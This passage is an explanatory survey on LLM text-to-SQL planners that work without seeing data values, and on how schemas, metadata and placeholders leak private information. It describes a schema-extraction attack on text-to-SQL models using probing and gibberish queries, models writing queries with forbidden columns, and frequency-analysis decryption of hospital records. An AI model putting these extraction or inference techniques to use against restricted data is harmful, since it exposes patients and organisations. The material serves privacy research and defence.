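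However, even the plain version of this experiment measures a system that uses the data. The software runs many candidate queries on the database, repairs the ones that fail or return nothing, and compares the results to pick an answer. A model that can't see the values may misspell one, but the resulting query often returns nothing, so the system has a chance to repair it before scoring.

Kakkar and colleagues, at JPMorganChase, start from an even richer prompt, with each column's minimum, maximum, most frequent values and a few examples. They let the model, Gemma 4 31B, run queries, profile columns and search for stored spellings, which raised accuracy from 69.69% to 71.71%. After reinforcement learning, in which the model practised with these tools and received rewards for correct queries, it scored 73.66% with the tools and 70.14% without them. Their best version reached 74.77% by voting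 over 16 attempts, which put it first on BIRD's single-model leaderboard in August 2026. The experiment shows that looking things up helps a model that has already seen sample values, but the paper reports no results without those samples.

| Experiment | Model | Baseline prompt | Addition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajkumar and colleagues, Spider | Codex | Schema | Three rows per table | 59.9 → 67.0 |
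| Chang and Fosler-Lussier, Spider | Later Codex | Schema | Three values per column | 73.1 → 75.7 |
| Sheng and colleagues, BIRD | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Schema and hints | Three rows per table | 56.84 → 59.39 |
| Luo and colleagues, BIRD | Qwen3-Coder | Schema and hints, with candidate queries run on the data | Stored values that resemble the question's words | 69.82 → 71.45 |
| Kakkar and colleagues, BIRD | Gemma 4 31B | Schema, hints, sample values and statistics | Tools for querying and searching the data | 69.69 → 71.71 |

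The table is weak evidence that stronger models need the values less, because the baselines differ and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained less than the larger Qwen model. The BIRD rows support a narrower claim that, for the models listed, a planner with real names, types and a good hint scores roughly two points lower when it doesn't see samples.

### Taking the hints away

Much of the systems' accuracy depends on the hints. When Yun and Lee removed the hints from several systems, accuracy fell by between 8.35 and 20.86 points. The biggest drop was for DAIL-SQL, a method of prompting GPT-4, which went from 56.32% to 35.46%.

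Hints also contain formulas and expert knowledge, such as the fact that a hematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) of 52 or more is above the normal range. Some of this loss therefore comes from lacking that knowledge, rather than from not knowing how the database writes its values. But Yun and Lee argue that most of the non-mathematical knowledge in the hints is already present in the database and its documentation. They built SEED to recover it automatically. SEED picks out keywords from the question, runs small queries to check what the likely columns contain, and writes a hint from the results.

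With these automatic hints, DAIL-SQL's score recovered to 53.19%. Results for other systems were mixed. CodeS, a family of smaller models trained for SQL, did better with SEED's hints than with the human ones. One version of the CHESS system scored 63.04% with human hints, 54.69% with none, and between 54.11% and 56.26% with SEED's.

How much a model loses by not seeing the values depends heavily on the documentation. Sample rows added about two and a half points for a model that had hints, while automatic hints added almost 18 for one that had none. We can't credit all 18 to stored values, because SEED also reads the database's description files and imitates the style of BIRD's own hints. But we shouldn't expect the small losses on BIRD to carry over to a hospital where only one administrator knows what the column codes mean. Kakkar and colleagues also found that, without tools, their untrained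 model did better on the questions BIRD labels "challenging" (74.89%) than on the "simple" ones (69.30%), possibly because the hard questions have richer hints.

This suggests an easy fix for the hospital. Someone who knows the admission form can write down that `hiv_status` uses 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and the planner can receive that line with the schema. The line passes the swapping test because it stays the same whoever the patients are. A list that software extracts from the rows might look identical, but it would fail the test because it would change if the last positive patient's record were removed from the table.

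The documentation has to be right. Yun and Lee found errors in 105 of the development set's hints, and another 148 questions had no hint. One hint gave a status as `'restricted'` where the table had `'Restricted'`. Correcting the 105 faulty hints raised the largest CodeS model's accuracy on those questions from 44.76% to 54.29%.

### How blind queries go wrong

A code list works for a column with two or three possible values, but it works less well for countries, drugs or company names, where there may be thousands of values and users have their own words for them. *Alpha-SQL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example, in which the user writes "America" but the table contains "United States". In Chang and Fosler-Lussier's version, the question is about American students, and the right condition could be `country = 'USA'` or `country = 'The United States of America'`. Both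 are valid SQL, and the schema doesn't show which is right.

An otherwise correct query can fail because of one lowercase letter. In a worked example from Kakkar and colleagues, a user asks about schools in one Californian county. The model writes `"County Name" = 'alameda'`, runs the query and gets no rows. It then searches the column for similar entries, finds "Alameda", checks another column for missing numbers, and submits a corrected query. A content-blind planner would have stopped after the first query.

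Sometimes the planner can't tell which column to search. Yun and Lee mention a question containing the word "Fremont", which could be a county, a school district or a city. A person would query each column to find out.

Other problems come from missing documentation rather than missing data. One BIRD database has columns called A2, A3, A4 and A5. Luo and colleagues add short comments explaining them, such as that A4 is the number of inhabitants in a district. The schema gives A4's type as text, and text sorts character by character, which ranks "88884" above "1204953". A planner can avoid this error without seeing either number. It can tell from the comment that the column holds a quantity and from the schema that the database stores it as text, so it can convert the column to numbers before sorting.

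Units are harder, because the planner can't tell from the type of a numeric column called `rate` whether 0.5 means half or half a percent. Kakkar and colleagues list unit confusion, date formats and mismatched types in join columns among the problems that most often break queries on BIRD. Li and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that traced 20% of one system's errors on BIRD to wrong filter columns or wrong values.

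A user who sees an empty result at least knows that something is wrong. When the query returns a count, as the hospital's does, the same kind of mismatch produces a plausible zero.

The executor can catch this because it has the data. Before running a query, it can check whether each quoted value occurs in the column. If one doesn't, it can replace "America" with "United States" or ask the doctor to choose, without involving the planner. Li and colleagues do the lookup less privately. Their software retrieves the matching entries and adds them to what they call the database schema prompt, so the planner receives real values labelled as schema. It also compares meanings with an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, and this requires sending text from the database to an outside company. Even a design that hides the values from the planner can leak the column through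 its search tool.

### Writing the report before seeing the numbers

Many office tasks end in a paragraph of text instead of a number, and *FACTS* (Yuan, Shabani and Liu, 2025) extends the blind approach to these. Given a request such as "summarise gross income for this year", the system writes a template that combines SQL queries to fetch the numbers with a text that has gaps and simple rules for filling them. One template fetches the three accounts with the highest savings balances and prints a sentence for each, or a fallback line if there are none.

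The system works in three stages. First, a model reads the request and the schema, and proposes which columns matter and which rows to leave out, for example those where `category = 'expense'`. Next, it writes the queries, which run locally. Finally, it writes the text. At each stage, a "council" of three models votes on whether to accept the work. If the council rejects it, the council's comments guide a revision.

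Yuan and colleagues had people check 200 of the results. The queries matched the intent in 97% of cases and fetched the right facts in 94%. The text reported those facts faithfully in 98%. Multiplying the last two figures puts the share of factually correct summaries at about 92%. The council was a limited safeguard, since about 6% of the queries it approved gave wrong results.

Systems that read the table had no obvious advantage over FACTS, which doesn't. On a benchmark with several linked tables, FACTS scored 70.8 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, while a method that puts the full tables in the prompt scored 57.0. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because FACTS makes many more model calls. But a model can easily make mistakes when it adds up a column by reading it, and a database is better suited to that task.

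The template can also be reused, so for ten yearly tables that share a schema, the models run once and the software fills in the text for each table. In tests on tables of 100 to 1,000 rows, the running time of FACTS stayed flat, while two competitors slowed down as the tables grew. However, renaming a column may break the template, and the system doesn't detect this by itself.

Yuan and colleagues describe their system as sending only schemas to the models, but by the swapping test it sends more. If a query fails or returns nothing, the council receives the error and the output. The council also checks whether the finished summary satisfies the request, which requires reading the real values in it. The hospital could avoid this by building the template on a table of invented patients and then running it on the real one, but it would not find out while building the template that `'expense'`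 is actually `'EXP'`.

### Choosing predictors by their names

Statistics provides another test of how useful names are. Suppose the hospital wants to predict heart failure and has hundreds of measurements per patient. A model that uses all of them takes more resources and can perform worse, so analysts select a subset. Standard methods use the data to make this selection. The LASSO, for example, fits a model with a penalty that pushes the weights of weak predictors to zero.

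Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024), in *LLM-Select*, asked language models to choose from the names. In the simplest version, the prompt names one measurement and the outcome, and asks for an importance score between 0 and 1. If $c_j$ is the name of measurement $j$, $c_y$ the name of the outcome and $\mathcal{M}$ the language model, the score is

$$s_j = \mathcal{M}(\mathrm{prompt}(c_j, c_y)).$$

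The analyst keeps the measurements with the highest scores and trains an ordinary statistical model on the real data for those columns, so only the selection is blind. With GPT-4, the resulting predictions were often about as good as those from the LASSO, on datasets from finance, healthcare and criminal justice. In a second version, the language model ranks all the names at once. In a third, it picks measurements one at a time and sees how well the predictions did after each choice, so this version fails the swapping test.

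Jeong and colleagues point out why this result is surprising. Two datasets can have identical column names but completely different contents, because of who was sampled or what else influenced the outcome, and a model given only the names has to produce the same answer for both. Its training can cover the link between blood pressure and heart failure, but the column names don't show that this hospital's blood pressure monitor was broken for a year, or that staff ordered a certain test only for patients who were already very ill. The method should therefore do well where the local data resemble the medical literature and poorly where they don't.

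Unlike data-driven methods, it works before there are any data. A hospital planning a study could use it to decide which blood tests to pay for.

### Tasks that need a reader

What the successful cases have in common is that a competent person could write the full instructions without looking at a row. Counting patients with a certain status is like this once we know the code for the status. So are joining tables, averaging a column, filling in a quarterly report and listing plausible predictors. For these, a planner with real names and decent documentation loses little. (If the names are hidden too, it has much less to go on.)

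Some tasks require searching the stored values, but ordinary software can do the search. For example, it can find the stored spelling of "America" or the column that contains "Fremont". The planner can work without seeing the values if the executor runs the search and does not return the result to it.

Free text is harder to query without seeing the values. Suppose Patients had a column of doctors' notes, and someone asked how many patients had complained of nausea. A blind planner can write a query that searches for the word. The query will run without error, but it will count a patient whose note says "denies nausea" and miss one who "felt sick all morning". The planner can add more phrases, but it has to guess how the notes are worded and can't check whether it has included enough phrases.

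Summarising a patient's notes or judging whether a letter of complaint is serious requires a model that reads the text, such as the small local one that Pawlak and colleagues suggest. A content-blind planner can still select last month's letters, send each to that model and count the verdicts, but the quality of the answer then depends on the model that reads the letters.

Open-ended exploration has a similar limitation. If a doctor asks whether anything in the admissions data looks strange, the planner can write checks for predictable problems, such as a discharge date earlier than the admission date, but someone has to look at the data to notice problems that nobody predicted.

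## What schemas and metadata reveal about the data

A planner can use names, codes and descriptions to write good queries without seeing a row, but this metadata also contains information about the people in the rows. The company that runs the model receives all of this metadata, and any user who can get the model to repeat it may receive it too.

### Names, ranges and counts

Table and column names such as `hiv_status` can themselves be sensitive, and a table called `planned_layoffs` would suggest that layoffs were planned even if it were empty. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026), which describes a text-to-SQL system for Oracle databases, suggests giving the model only the columns appropriate to the user's role, or running the model on the organisation's own machines. Leaving out the names altogether cut the system's main accuracy score from 62.6% to 2.2%.

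A schema may list the values allowed in a patient table's diagnosis column. If software collects that list from the column itself, it contains only diseases that at least one patient has. In a small town, one rare disease on the list may be enough for a neighbour to work out who has it. A list copied from a manual reveals nothing about the patients.

Ranges taken from the rows can also expose one person's record, as the highest repair bill in the wildlife table exposed one aircraft's. If the description gives the patients' ages as 0 to 104, anyone who knows the town's only 104-year-old can tell that he is in the database.

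A single row count usually reveals little, but a change in the count can reveal something about one person. Suppose a hospital keeps its HIV patients in a separate table, and the table grows from 212 rows to 213 on the day a colleague visited. A reader who knows about the visit can reasonably guess that the colleague has HIV.

### Counting correct guesses

Zhan and Hai (2024), in *Will Sharing Metadata Leak Privacy?*, tried to measure how much lists and ranges give away. They consider a bank and an online shop that want to train a model together on the customers they share, without showing each other their records. The two companies first exchange metadata about their columns. Zhan and Hai suppose that one side uses the other's metadata to invent a full table, and count how many invented entries match the real ones in the same row.

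If a column has $N$ rows and $D$ allowed values, a uniform random guess is right with probability $1/D$ in each row, whatever the real value is. The expected number of correct guesses is therefore

$$N \cdot \frac{1}{D} = \frac{N}{D}.$$

Their example is a table of four employees aged 18, 22, 22 and 26. The range from 18 to 26 contains nine whole numbers, so the guesser gets 4/9 of an age right on average. The four work in three departments, which gives 4/3. Zhan and Hai say there is a leak when the expected count is at least one, so on their definition the list of departments leaks and the range of ages doesn't. (They describe 4/9 as a probability, but it is an average. The chance of getting at least one age right is $1-(8/9)^4$, or about 38%, and for departments it is about 80%.)

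In a set of 132 heart-scan records, random guesses matched 44 entries in each of three columns with three possible values, and 33 entries in a fourth column with four possible values. These counts match the formula $N/D$, where $N$ is the number of records and $D$ is the number of possible values in the column.

But the count is a poor measure of privacy because it includes lucky guesses. If a hospital has 1,000 patients and hiv_status is either positive or negative, someone who tosses a coin for each patient will get about 500 right. That is far above the threshold of one, but the guesser doesn't know which 500 are correct. Any large table with a short list of codes would be counted as leaking by this standard.

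A guesser with some background knowledge also does better than random guessing. Suppose ten of the 1,000 patients are positive. Someone who knows that HIV is rare can answer "negative" every time and get 990 right. In general, always guessing the most common value gets $Np$ right, where $p$ is that value's share of the rows, and $p$ is never smaller than $1/D$. In the four-row table, guessing 22 for everyone gets two ages right, instead of the 4/9 expected from random guessing. But the person who got 990 right has learned nothing about any patient, since she would have guessed the same for a stranger. A better measure would compare what a reader believes about one particular patient before and after seeing the metadata. For a column whose description says only "positive or negative", the difference is close to zero.

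The calculation also leaves out what the ends of a range reveal. A reader who knows that software computed the range 18–26 from the rows knows that the youngest employee is 18 and the oldest is 26, and only needs to find out who they are.

### When one column determines another

Database designers also record dependencies between columns. A functional dependency $X \rightarrow Y$ means that any two rows with the same value of $X$ have the same value of $Y$. In the hospital's tables, for example, the hospital number determines the address.

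Zhan and Hai found that revealing a functional dependency doesn't help the guesser. Suppose postcode determines state. A guesser who knows this can assign each postcode a random state and use that mapping throughout the table. Each row's state is still right with probability $1/D$, so the expected number of correct states stays at $N/D$. Only the spread changes, because each entry in the mapping is either right or wrong in every row where it applies. On the heart-scan records, guesses that respected the functional dependencies matched 44.08, 43.95 and 32.82 entries on average, against 44, 44 and 33 without them.

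They also conclude that looser kinds of dependency add nothing, but their results for these are mixed. One kind limits how many different values of $Y$ can go with each value of $X$, and using it raised the matches in one column from 44 to 56. With another kind, sorting the rows by $X$ also sorts them by $Y$. Using it cut the average squared error of the guesses in one numerical column from 114 to 17, so a typical guess was off by about 4 instead of about 11. It made the guesses worse in some other columns. A single small dataset can't settle the matter, but the conclusion is safe only for strict dependencies. They advise sharing column names and dependencies while withholding allowed values and types, which doesn't suit a planner that needs types to write valid queries.

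Even for strict dependencies, the result assumes that the guesser starts with no real values. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* (Pappachan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where that assumption fails. Bobby, a faculty member, hides his hourly pay from other users, but Carrie, who is also on the faculty, hasn't hidden hers. All faculty members earn the same rate, so anyone who can see that Carrie earns $200 an hour knows that Bobby does too. If there is also a rule that staff in California can't earn more per hour than faculty, the same reader learns that Danny, a staff member, earns no more than $200 an hour.

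One experiment removed every person's state from a synthetic tax dataset with 14 columns and ten known dependencies. HoloClean, a program for repairing damaged data, then restored every state correctly using the other 13 columns. This shows the danger of hiding one column while showing the rest, but it doesn't show that anyone could recover the states from the schema alone.

Pappachan and colleagues' remedy is to hide more cells until a reader can't rule out any possible value of a protected cell. But a reader who works out why a cell is hidden can still learn something from its absence. Bobby and Danny share a postcode, and postcode determines state. If Bobby wants his state kept secret, the software may have to hide Danny's postcode too. A reader who knows why it was hidden can conclude that the two men live in the same state, and can then get Bobby's state from Danny's, which is still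 visible. Pappachan and colleagues therefore assume that readers don't know which cells the rules protect.

A strictly content-blind planner is in the position Zhan and Hai consider, knowing the rules that relate columns but having no actual record to apply them to. A few sample rows would provide such records. Suppose each ward in the hospital treats a single condition and the schema records that ward determines diagnosis. One sample row then reveals the diagnosis of every patient the planner later finds in the same ward.

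Ordinary permissions don't prevent users from inferring restricted data. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a user who isn't allowed to see salaries but can see hourly wages and hours worked, and can multiply them to get the salaries. The benchmark leaves out such inferences because rules about who may read which column can't express them.

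### Inventing plausible patients

A language model can guess what a dataset contains much better than chance, because its training text includes a great deal about patients, employees and voters. Hod, Rosenblatt and Stoyanovich (2025) measured how much this knowledge helps in *Do You Really Need Public Data?* They wanted realistic practice data for people who develop differentially private methods without access to the sensitive records. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B a dataset's topic and its schema, with a short description, a type and the allowed values for every column, and had each model produce stand-in records from that alone.

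In one version, the model wrote out the rows directly. In the other, it listed constraints (a ten-year-old can't have had ten years of schooling), decided which columns influence which others, assigned probabilities to those influences, and turned the result into a program that generates records.

Hod and colleagues then compared the stand-ins with real records that the models had not received. For one score, they took every set of three columns and compared how often each combination of values occurs in the two datasets. A score of 100 means perfect agreement.

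| Data compared with the private records | US census | Spanish disability survey | Workplace survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records from another place or year | 50.4 | 26.1 | 34.1 |
| Best set generated from the schema | 48.3 | 11.5 | 14.2 |
| Random allowed values | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each column drawn separately from its real distribution | 63.8 | 66.7 | 78.5 |

On the census, the best stand-in was almost as close to the national records as real records from Massachusetts were. On the two surveys, the best stand-in was less than half as close as an earlier edition of the same survey, and six of the eleven generated sets scored zero. Results for the census were similar on a stricter score that compares complete records, where the best stand-in scored 41.5 and Massachusetts scored 48.5. On the surveys, every generated set scored zero by this measure, but the earlier editions scored only 4.9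 and 6.7, because about 1,400 people can't cover two million possible combinations of answers.

The census result may depend heavily on memorisation, since American census data is widely available online. The records from the two surveys came out in April 2024, around or after the models' training cutoff, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them, though they could have seen the earlier editions.

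The last row of the table, which comes from the real data, shows the risk of adding a few statistics to a schema. A guesser who knows the share of each value in each column, rounded to two decimal places, can get far closer to the private records than any model got from the schema.

Yet the schema alone did let the models reconstruct something that those column shares leave out, namely which characteristics go together. Hod and colleagues trained classifiers on the disability survey under strict differential privacy, first giving them practice on other data. They scored the classifiers on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Practice on the earlier edition of the survey raised the score by 0.19, and practice on rows written by Claude raised it by 0.17. Practice on the separately drawn columns gave almost no benefit. (On the full census, no practice data helped much, real or invented,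 because 23,000 records were enough to learn from directly.)

None of this reveals much about any named person. The models never received anyone's answers, so they would have produced the same records if different people had taken part. They can reproduce general patterns, such as higher disability rates among older people, which hold whether or not a particular person took the survey. These patterns can still cause harm, for instance if an insurer uses them to charge a whole group more, but the insurer could have learned them without this schema.

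The exception is a reader who already knows that someone is in the table. If the table's name shows that it holds only brain tumour patients, that reader learns the person's diagnosis.

### Getting the schema out of the planner

An organisation may want to hide the schema itself from some users. For example, a junior clerk asking a hospital's system about opening hours doesn't need to know that an HIV column exists. But a text-to-SQL model has the schema in its prompt or learned it in training, and it writes answers using the schema's table and column names, which can reveal them to the user.

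*Unmasking Database Vulnerabilities* (Klisura and Rios, 2024) tests how much of a database's schema an outsider can recover by asking questions. The attacker can't access the database but sees the SQL that the model writes, as analysts often do so that they can check it. The attack starts with 50 inputs, some of them requests such as "Show the table names in the database" and the rest random strings of characters. GPT-4 drafts a schema from the replies and suggests other tables that probably exist, such as a table of courses if there is one of students. It then writes 30 ordinary questions to test the draft, such as which courses the students are taking, and uses the new replies to complete it.

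The attack targeted GPT-4, Llama 2, Llama 3 and three models with extra training in SQL (Code Llama, SQLCoder and T5-Large). Its success was measured by F1, which combines the share of guessed names that are right with the share of real names found, and equals 1 for a perfect reconstruction. For table names in the Spider databases, F1 ranged from 0.75 for T5-Large to 0.99 for Code Llama, with GPT-4 at 0.97.

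Columns were harder to identify. On BIRD, F1 for columns assigned to the right table was between 0.14 and 0.50. GPT-4's score rose from 0.35 to 0.60 when the attack began with 300 questions instead of 50. But these databases have five to seven tables on average, and a large company's database may have thousands.

The random strings alone recovered Spider's table names from Code Llama with an F1 of 0.96 and from GPT-4 with an F1 of 0.65. A model given gibberish instead of a question tends to write a query anyway, and the query has to mention a table.

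Klisura and Rios also tried telling the three general models to answer "N/A" to nonsense and to questions about the schema. When the attack used only random strings, this lowered its score against GPT-4 from 0.65 to 0.01. The full attack's score fell only from 0.97 to 0.77 against GPT-4 and from 0.98 to 0.90 against Llama 2, because its follow-up questions look like normal use. They recommend including in the prompt only the parts of the schema that the current user may see.

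Fei and Yang tested that advice two years later on BIRD, to which they had added user roles with different permissions. In runs of roughly 1,500 questions, they counted how often a model's query used a real column that the user wasn't allowed to see. When DeepSeek's coding model had the full schema, this happened about 495 times per run. When it had only the permitted columns, it still happened about 245 times, even though the schema no longer listed the forbidden ones. GPT-5-mini used forbidden columns more often with the shorter schema, 144 times compared with 69 with the full one.

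These models can often guess the name of a hidden column from the question and the columns around it. For example, `admitted` suggests `discharged`. The BIRD benchmark is public, so the models may have seen some of these names in training. The user can't tell whether a guessed column exists without trying the query, which the database should refuse to run, so a guess is not quite a disclosure. But if the database returns different errors for forbidden and nonexistent columns, the error message confirms the guess.

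*How well do LLMs comprehend and design relational database schemata?* (2026) tests how well GPT-4o-mini can guess missing parts of a schema. One part is masked at a time, such as the columns or the links between tables, and the model has to fill it in from the rest. The model recovered masked parts more often when the visible structure contained clues to them, and it had particular trouble with table names. It also recovered less when another model had first turned the schema into prose. A prose summary may therefore hide more than a trimmed schema does, but it would also lose details that a planner needs.

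Software can at least guarantee that a forbidden column never appears in a query. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) does this by blocking the column's name as the model writes the query, much as a type checker can block an ill-typed token. The method sometimes refuses a question that has a permitted answer, and it does not address what a user can infer by combining several permitted queries.

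### Who called whom, and when

Metadata can also mean records of events, such as which phone number called which, when, and for how long. These records omit what the callers said, but they are still data values, because they would differ for different people. The hospital's Admissions table is this kind of record, even though it contains no diagnoses.

In *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (2016), Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell crowdsourced phone records to see what they could learn from them. Matching the records to names was trivial. Some inferences were very personal; Bownds (2016) lists a relapse of multiple sclerosis, a heart rhythm problem, an abortion, an attempt to buy an automatic rifle and a plan to grow marijuana. A phone number often belongs to a clinic or a shop, so a few calls in the right order can reveal most of what the caller was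 doing.

The records also expose people who were never suspects, because phone users are densely connected. According to Stanford News (2016), the American government once searched up to three steps from a suspect's phone, to contacts of contacts of contacts. It later cut the limit to two steps to catch fewer people. Boing Boing (2016) quotes the researchers describing their sample as small and unrepresentative, and they could check many of their inferences only against Facebook data. Their cases are examples of what call records can reveal and don't show how often this happens.

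Location records are even more distinctive. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied fifteen months of movements by 1.5 million people, recorded to the nearest phone mast and hour. Four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of them, according to the abstract, reprinted by OODA Loop (2013). An observer who knows four places where someone was, and when, can usually find the rest of that person's movements in the data.

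They found that blurring the data does little to reduce uniqueness, which falls with roughly the 1/10 power of the resolution. Making the records ten times coarser multiplies uniqueness by $10^{-1/10}$, or about 0.79. Halving it would require making them about $2^{10}$, or roughly a thousand, times coarser, if the rule still held at that scale.

An agent that sorts a mailbox by sender, recipient and date without opening any messages still sees a lot of information, even if its makers call it content-blind. So does a planner that receives rows from the Admissions table with the names removed.

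A study of brain scans, which usually come with a file of metadata about each participant, had more reassuring results. In *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging*, Kibsgaard, Jwa and colleagues (2026) checked eight openly available datasets with 3,662 participants. They measured how unusual each participant's details were and, following the archive's rules, didn't try to identify anyone. They found two people whom someone could have identified by linking their combination of details to other sources, and had those datasets changed. The risk was small in the other six, though nearly all had something worth fixing.

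These records differ from phone records largely in quantity. A participant has one row with an age, a sex and perhaps an income bracket, while a phone user leaves thousands of timed entries. Researchers had also prepared the brain data for publication. Other collections of this kind can be riskier, especially when a disease is rare. *Semantic alignment of the German Human Genome-Phenome Archive metadata model* gives the example of a 24-year-old man from a minority group who has breast cancer, and notes that such metadata can count as personal data under European law.

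In the brain datasets, the risk came almost entirely from everyday facts such as age, race, height and place of residence. An intruder could use these to find a participant's medical scores. One study of drinking included only one woman aged 25, so anyone who knew her age and that she had taken part could have found her row and read her answers about alcohol. Kibsgaard and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the ages. They also found that removing heights from another study, of 464 adults, cut the number of unique rows from 350 to 159, and they doubt that anyone studying the scans would need the heights.

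## Replacing names and values with symbols

A hospital that wants to hide even the word `hiv_status` from the company running the model can replace it with a symbol such as C3. A trusted program on the hospital's side makes the replacement, keeps a private list of what each symbol stands for, and sends the model only the symbols. When the model's answer comes back, the program uses the list to restore the originals. The symbols, called *placeholders*, can stand for table names, column names or values. Lawyers call data treated this way pseudonymised rather than anonymous, because somebody still holds the list.

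### Moving data without reading it

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, a post from November 2025, describes the simplest form. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. In the post's example, an agent copies customers' contact details from a spreadsheet into Salesforce, a customer database. The agent writes a program to do this, and the rows normally stay where the program runs. If the agent prints some of them, the client (the software between the model and its tools) first replaces the personal details, so the model sees something like this:

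```
email: [EMAIL_1], phone: [PHONE_1], name: [NAME_1]
```

When the data moves on to Salesforce, the client looks up the symbols and restores the real details.

This works because the import, like `reverse`, moves values without inspecting them, so a symbol can stand in for a real address. It would not work if the model had to match two spellings of the same customer's name. The post does not report how many names and numbers the client fails to recognise.

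Most agents take several steps, and *PAAC* (2026) points out that tools keep returning values that were not in the original query. The local program therefore has to replace values in every result, not just in the first prompt. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection*, built a system that does this and tested it on de-identified hospital records. A remote model wrote programs to answer questions about the records. Its prompt included four earlier solutions as examples, which contained patient identifiers and other protected values. Without protection, at least one such value reached the remote model in 78.5% of trials.

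How much text the program replaces strongly affects accuracy. If it replaces only the identifier, the model can still read `lookup(patient=h7)` and learn how to write a lookup. If it replaces the whole field, the model can't see the operation either. With a DeepSeek model as the planner, replacing whole fields gave correct answers in 52% of trials, and replacing only the sensitive parts gave 84%. With a MiniMax model, the figures were 6% and 77%. Protected values leaked in at most 1% of trials in all four cases. When Li and colleagues switched off the step that restores the values, DeepSeek's score fell from 84% to 5%, because lookups then searched for placeholders such as `h7`, which don't exist in the database.

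The finer method did worse on privacy in a second test, on shopping searches. It let protected search terms through in 7% of trials with DeepSeek and 12% with MiniMax, while replacing whole fields let them through in 0.67% of trials with either model. The finer method relies on a small local model to pick out the sensitive words, and that model can miss some.

### What a placeholder should look like

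Replacing a value with a generic label can hide the form of the value, which a model relies on. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) gives the example of a path ending in `acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf`. Replacing the whole path with PATH hides Bob's layoff, but also hides that the file is a PDF in a folder of legal documents. The paper's program instead produces `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`. For passwords and access keys, it substitutes a random string in the same format, because a label such as API_KEY can make a model conclude that the key is missing.

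In tests of four models on 200 artificial office and programming tasks, every model had a 2.5% success rate with generic labels. Placeholders that also gave the type of the hidden value raised this to 20.5% to 38.5%, depending on the model. SlotGuard's replacements reached 89.5% to 100%, compared with 93.5% to 100% for the original text.

The useful parts of a path, such as "Legal" and ".pdf", remain visible and reveal information, and Xia and Park say that their method doesn't make the text anonymous. Its protection also depends on recognising a secret wherever it appears. When a key appeared in pieces or inside a longer string, ordinary typed placeholders left enough visible to reconstruct 23.5% of the 852 keys planted in the test. SlotGuard tracks such fragments across steps, and none of the 852 keys leaked.

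*SurrogateShield* (2026) replaces personal details with realistic false ones of the same type, such as the invented name Maria Lopez instead of the placeholder [NAME_1]. This gives the model more natural text to work with. But if the program then fails to restore the original name, the mistake is harder to notice than a leftover [NAME_1], because Maria Lopez looks like a real person.

Restoring values needs care because models don't always copy symbols exactly. If a model changes a placeholder or makes up a new one, the local program in *PromptGraph* (2026) leaves it unresolved instead of guessing the value. SlotGuard also checks that a restored path is of the expected type and lies inside the permitted folders. Without these checks, a model, or someone who had manipulated it, could use restoration to reach files unrelated to the task.

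### Counting the symbols

A program that replaces values usually has to give the same value the same symbol each time. Otherwise the model can't link two admissions of the same patient. But if the model receives many rows, it can count how often each symbol occurs.

Suppose the hospital sends out 1,000 patient rows with every diagnosis replaced by a symbol, and a reader has published figures for similar hospitals. (These numbers are invented.)

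| Symbol | Rows | Diagnosis with the same rank in the published figures | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 540 | High blood pressure | 51% |
| D1 | 290 | Diabetes | 31% |
| D4 | 140 | Asthma | 15% |
| D2 | 30 | HIV | 3% |

The reader matches the most common symbol with the most common diagnosis, the second most common symbol with the second most common diagnosis, and so on. This is *frequency analysis*, which al-Kindi described in the ninth century as a way to break ciphers. The percentages needn't agree exactly, as long as the order is the same.

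Naveed, Kamara and Wright (2015), in *Inference Attacks on Property-Preserving Encrypted Databases*, attacked a kind of encrypted database that companies were starting to sell. These databases encrypt equal values in a column to the same string, so that a server can search for matches without decrypting them. For the attack, each string is equivalent to a long placeholder. The encrypted records came from the 200 largest hospitals in a 2009 sample of American inpatients, and each hospital had at least 12,975 patients. The published figures used for comparison came from a 2004 sample made up almost entirely of other hospitals.

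They also tried choosing the matching that minimises the total squared difference between the two sets of frequencies, and it decrypted exactly the same entries. There is a simple reason for this. Take two symbols with frequencies $a \ge a'$ and two values with frequencies $b \ge b'$. Matching them in the opposite order instead of by rank changes the total by

$$(a-b')^2+(a'-b)^2-(a-b)^2-(a'-b')^2 = 2(a-a')(b-b') \ge 0,$$

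so matching by rank is never worse.

Some columns in these databases also preserve order so the server can sort them. A second attack exploited that order. The table shows how much each attack recovered.

| Column | Equal values get equal symbols | Symbols also keep the order |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying (4 levels) | All patients in 99% of hospitals | All patients in every hospital |
| Severity of disease (4 levels) | All patients in 51% of hospitals | All patients in every hospital |
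| Length of stay (365 values) | At least 83% of patients in half of hospitals | At least 99.77% of patients in every hospital |
| Age (125 values) | At least 10% of patients in 84.5% of hospitals | At least 99% of patients in 82.5% of hospitals |

High scores can be misleading when one value is very common. Someone who answers "negative" for every HIV test, for example, will usually be right. This partly explains the 83% for length of stay, since most patients stay only a few days and the attacker needs to decode only a few symbols. But for the column recording whether a patient died in hospital, the attack was right about every patient in all 200 hospitals, including the ones who died. It did much worse on the main diagnosis, which has 25 categories, recovering it for at least 40% of patients in only 27.5% of hospitals.

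Hiding the column names gave little protection. A column with two distinct symbols could be sex, and one with about 125 is probably age. When several columns had similar counts, Naveed and colleagues chose the one whose frequencies fitted best. This method always distinguished sex from death in hospital. For race, type of admission and who pays the bill, it found the right column in 116 to 152 of the 200 hospitals, depending on the attribute.

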